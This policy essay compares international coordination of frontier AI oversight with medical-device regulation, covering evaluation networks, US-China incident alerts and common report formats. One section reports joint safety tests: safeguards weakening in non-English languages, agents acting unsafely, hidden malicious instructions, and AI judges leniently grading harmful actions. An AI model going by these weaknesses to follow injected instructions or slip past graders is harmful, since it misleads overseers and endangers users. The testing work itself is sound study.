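A fault in a frontier model hosted on its developer's servers can reach users in every country on the same day. AI authorities therefore have at least as much reason to work together as device regulators had, but fewer means of doing so.

### What device regulators had at the start

The regulators who set up the IMDRF in 2011 had legal power over the products they discussed. They had trained reviewers, either on their own staff or in private bodies they supervised. They also had a shared vocabulary from nearly twenty years of the GHTF, and the industry wanted to prepare one set of documents instead of many.

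AI authorities fall furthest short on legal power, because the officials who meet internationally are mostly not the ones who enforce the law. The FDA represents the US at the IMDRF and also decides whether a device may be sold there. In the equivalent AI network, the US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. The binding US laws are those of California, New York and Illinois, whose agencies are not members. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator. The EU's AI Office both belongs to the network and enforces the law, so it is the only member that clearly could require developers to use a common form if the network agreed on one.

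Frontier AI has few reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations describes people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and notes that they are increasingly concentrated in private companies. A shared vocabulary has barely begun to develop. California, for instance, has no definition of a "substantially modified" model that another government could copy.

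Industry demand for harmonisation is also weaker than it was for devices. In 1992 a pump maker answered differently worded questions from five agencies. OpenAI uses one framework document for both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, so a common form would save it less work than it would have saved the pump maker. Demand will probably grow as more places legislate. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

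### Four bodies that might take the forum's part

The closest AI equivalent of the IMDRF is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They renamed it in December 2025 and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the mandate fairly well, since members study how to measure what models can do and leave their governments to decide how to respond to the results. Some also use the network to promote their national interests. For example, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

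The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators running existing tests that software can grade. It advises them to define what they are measuring, draw out the model's best performance, score every model in the same way, and check a sample of the automated grades against human judgement. It does not cover designing new tests or interpreting results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how a model tends to behave or how much it helps a novice. Frontier AI laws depend heavily on those assessments. Members plan to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

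The OECD runs a reporting framework for the G7, based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Taking part is voluntary, the OECD does not audit the answers, and no regulator enforces the framework.

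International standards committees have a broader membership. The members of SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, are national standards bodies, including those of the US and China. The committee wrote ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard under which Anthropic holds a certificate. A standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it, but a regulator can add that requirement later, as the FDA did with ISO 13485.

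Separately, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that Washington uses the term "super intelligence" and Beijing uses AI.

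The governments also plan to exchange good practice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But they have not publicly explained who would staff the alert channel, which incidents count or what happens after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

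### What the joint tests found

The AI institutes have run three published joint tests, which is more practical work than device regulators usually do together. The tests were mainly meant to find out whether institutes in different countries could test a model in the same way.

The US, the UK and Singapore led the first joint testing exercise, a pilot in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes it as a "proof-of-concept". The pilot used public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, it showed that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

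*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which Singapore led and which covered ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and tested two models with them, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few people to check the answers, so small differences between languages mean little.

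The third test, in July 2025, was on agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and the UK led one on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first strand one model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Each model had only 156 tasks in each language. Even if these were a random sample, a result near 46% in one language would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

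The most useful finding for regulators is how often the two other AI models used as judges disagreed with people about whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one model disagreed in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, and in one case they treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An authority that relied on a foreign test would therefore need to know who or what graded it.

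Some apparently good results were also misleading. Canada's institute found that hidden malicious instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, but concluded that this was because the models were worse at following them in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. In the hacking strand, software faults in the test environment occurred in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the test may have understated what the models could do.

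Even the English results vary within the report. Canada's chapter gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's gives it as 60%. The two institutes may have treated unclassifiable cases differently. This three-point gap doesn't matter in an experiment, but it could if a legal duty began at a pass rate of 58%.

An institute that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what each member did in three joint tests. The lead institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools in every test. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but the lead institute ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests, though they could not tell whether either had wanted to. They also found that the US did not take part in the third test,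 and found no published test after it.

### A possible order of convergence

The IMDRF's members have adopted shared terms and codes much more widely than arrangements that require them to exchange records, although device regulators did not follow a neat plan. Frontier AI authorities could also begin with shared terms and codes, since these are easier to adopt.

| Step | Nearest AI effort | What is missing | Who would have to act |
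|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | The network's terminology list; ISO/IEC 22989 | Agreed meanings for legal terms such as "substantially modified" and "serious incident" | The network, with the AI Office and the three US states |
| Report formats and incident codes | The OECD's questions for developers and its incident framework | A required form, fault codes, exact model versions and confidentiality agreements | The OECD to draft; the AI Office and state agencies to adopt |
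| A shared audit | The auditors promised under the White House accord; ISO/IEC 42001 | A public manual, common grades and a power to stop recognising bad auditors | US legislators and the European Commission |
| Reliance | The joint tests | Guaranteed access to models and the ability to repeat a test | Two authorities that already trust each other |

Agreeing on common terms would be the easiest step. California lets large developers set their own test for a "substantially modified" model, so they could adopt a common definition without any change in the law. The network could propose one that covers new tools and extra run time as well as further training.

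Incident codes would come next because they are useful even to authorities that share nothing else. If California and the EU both recorded the code "irreversible action without confirmation" and the same model version, each could search its own files as soon as the other issued a public warning. The US and China could use a short list of codes to agree on which incidents justify an alert.

The auditing step needs legislation, since the White House accord gives no authority any power over auditors. But a modest version would suit the US and the EU, because California's law and the EU Code both expect developers to follow their own frameworks. One auditor could check for both authorities whether a company had run the pre-release tests it promised, much as a single audit serves five device regulators.

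Reliance should start small. The AI Office might accept a British test of one model's hacking abilities instead of repeating it, while still deciding for itself whether the model's safeguards were good enough. It would need to know which version was tested, the computing budget and how the results were graded. It would stop relying on the test once the developer changed the model in a way that could affect the result.

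### One model report in California, New York and the EU

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases a new model in March 2027, when New York's duties will apply. New York modelled its law closely on California's, so one public report should largely satisfy both laws. For the EU, the developer also completes a documentation form and sends the AI Office a Model Report.

| Field | California and New York | EU Code | Do they match? |
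|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Required | Required | Yes |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | Required | Required | Yes |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Required | Required | Yes |
| Risk assessment | A summary, for catastrophic risks | The full assessment, for systemic risks | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their reports, or the reason for having none | Partly |
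| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | No separate field | Required, with the conditions under which the argument would fail | No |
| Computation and energy used in training | Not required | Required | No |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | No |

The fields that match are the least informative. All three authorities ask for intended uses, but a developer can answer so broadly that almost no use is excluded. The risk assessments overlap more than the table suggests, because a developer could write the EU version first and summarise it for the two states. A common form could therefore have a public core and a confidential annex, and each authority could ask for the parts its law requires. But the form would save little if authorities adopted it as slowly as device regulators have adopted their common table of contents.

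### Does secrecy rule out reliance?

A regulator that relies on another regulator's review of a medical device, such as a pump, can usually ask to see the evidence. But an AI institute that discovers how a model could help someone attack a power grid may not want to share the details, even with a friendly government. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA, which oversees the brokerage industry, has never produced an examination that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI evaluator soon would.

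According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators would openly state the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Another authority could then judge whether the test was well designed, though it could not confirm the result.

For tests of weapons and hacking capabilities, secrecy probably limits reliance to countries that already share intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to reliance on tests for fraud, flattery or bad medical advice. The joint tests provide little evidence about whether secrecy prevents reliance, because the institutes drew most of their tasks from public collections and so had few secrets to protect.

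### Would a handful of developers make it easier?

METR's comparison of frontier safety policies covered twelve developers, whereas 559 groups of manufacturers have AI devices on the FDA's list. Because there are so few frontier developers, a common template could cover most of them within months. Authorities could also learn each developer's habits, which no device regulator can do for every manufacturer.

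The same companies have more influence over the rules than any one device maker. They decide which outsiders may test an unreleased model, and they employ many of the people who can do such testing. There are few enough experts that people can move between roles quickly. Of those who worked on Singer, Bateman and colleagues' report about California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another now works for the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise and aren't evidence of wrongdoing, but they make it harder to find reviewers with no ties to the companies they review.

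Most leading developers are American, which also makes coordination harder. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. The IMDRF lets companies comment on drafts and join some working groups, but only regulators vote. That arrangement seems better suited to AI.

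### Could China take part?

China has a full vote in the IMDRF but is not a member of the AI network. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials see safety talks with China as in America's own interest because they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same argument about the US, which would give both governments reason to attend the talks but reveal little.

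Countries face larger obstacles to coordinating frontier AI oversight than they did with device regulation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Countries don't restrict exports of simple medical devices for fear of losing a military lead, as they do with AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but that distrust could hinder progress, EconoTimes reported.

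China has adopted most of the IMDRF's shared guidance, but not the data set for exchanging records. This suggests that for AI, it could agree on terms in the standards committee and on alerts with the US, without joining an audit programme or accepting foreign evaluations. Such agreements would be worthwhile because the most urgent need is for each government to recognise an accident in the other's systems, which they can do without trusting each other's test results.

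### Can a slow process suit models replaced within months?

Device regulators still differ on risk classes after three decades of harmonisation work, and one document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) can take two years to produce. At that pace, developers would release many newer versions of a frontier model before regulators agreed on a common test for it.

The AI network has worked faster in some ways, running three joint tests within nine months of its founding. But it published its first guidance a year after the third test, and the guidance left out agents, the subject of that test. By then, agents were already doing much of the work that worries regulators.

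Countries have good reason to be selective about what they harmonise. Definitions, incident codes and audit grades can outlast dozens of models, but test questions and capability thresholds go out of date sooner, so authorities should keep those in separate lists that they can revise several times a year. The IMDRF already does something similar for devices by updating its adverse event codes annually without renegotiating the whole reporting system.

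### Would common rules settle at the weakest level?

Governments that decide by consensus may agree only on what the least willing of them already accepts. The network's first guidance could be an early example, because it covers tests that are relatively easy to automate and leaves out more contentious ones. Its members, however, say they focused on automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first.

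A common argument for coordination is that device regulators treated common documents as a minimum. The EU wrote much stricter device rules in 2017 and stayed in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Brazil accepts the shared audit but still issues its own certificate. An AI authority could likewise accept the common form and then demand more tests, or refuse a model that another country had allowed.

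A shared minimum standard can still lead stricter countries to weaken their rules, because companies that meet it will ask why one market requires more. The EU is now considering loosening some of the device rules it tightened alone, although shortages of devices and notified bodies are a major reason.

The device precedent is less reassuring within the US, where federal law generally stops states from setting device requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. A similar clause in a weak federal AI statute could override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Non-binding international guidance could not override those laws by itself.
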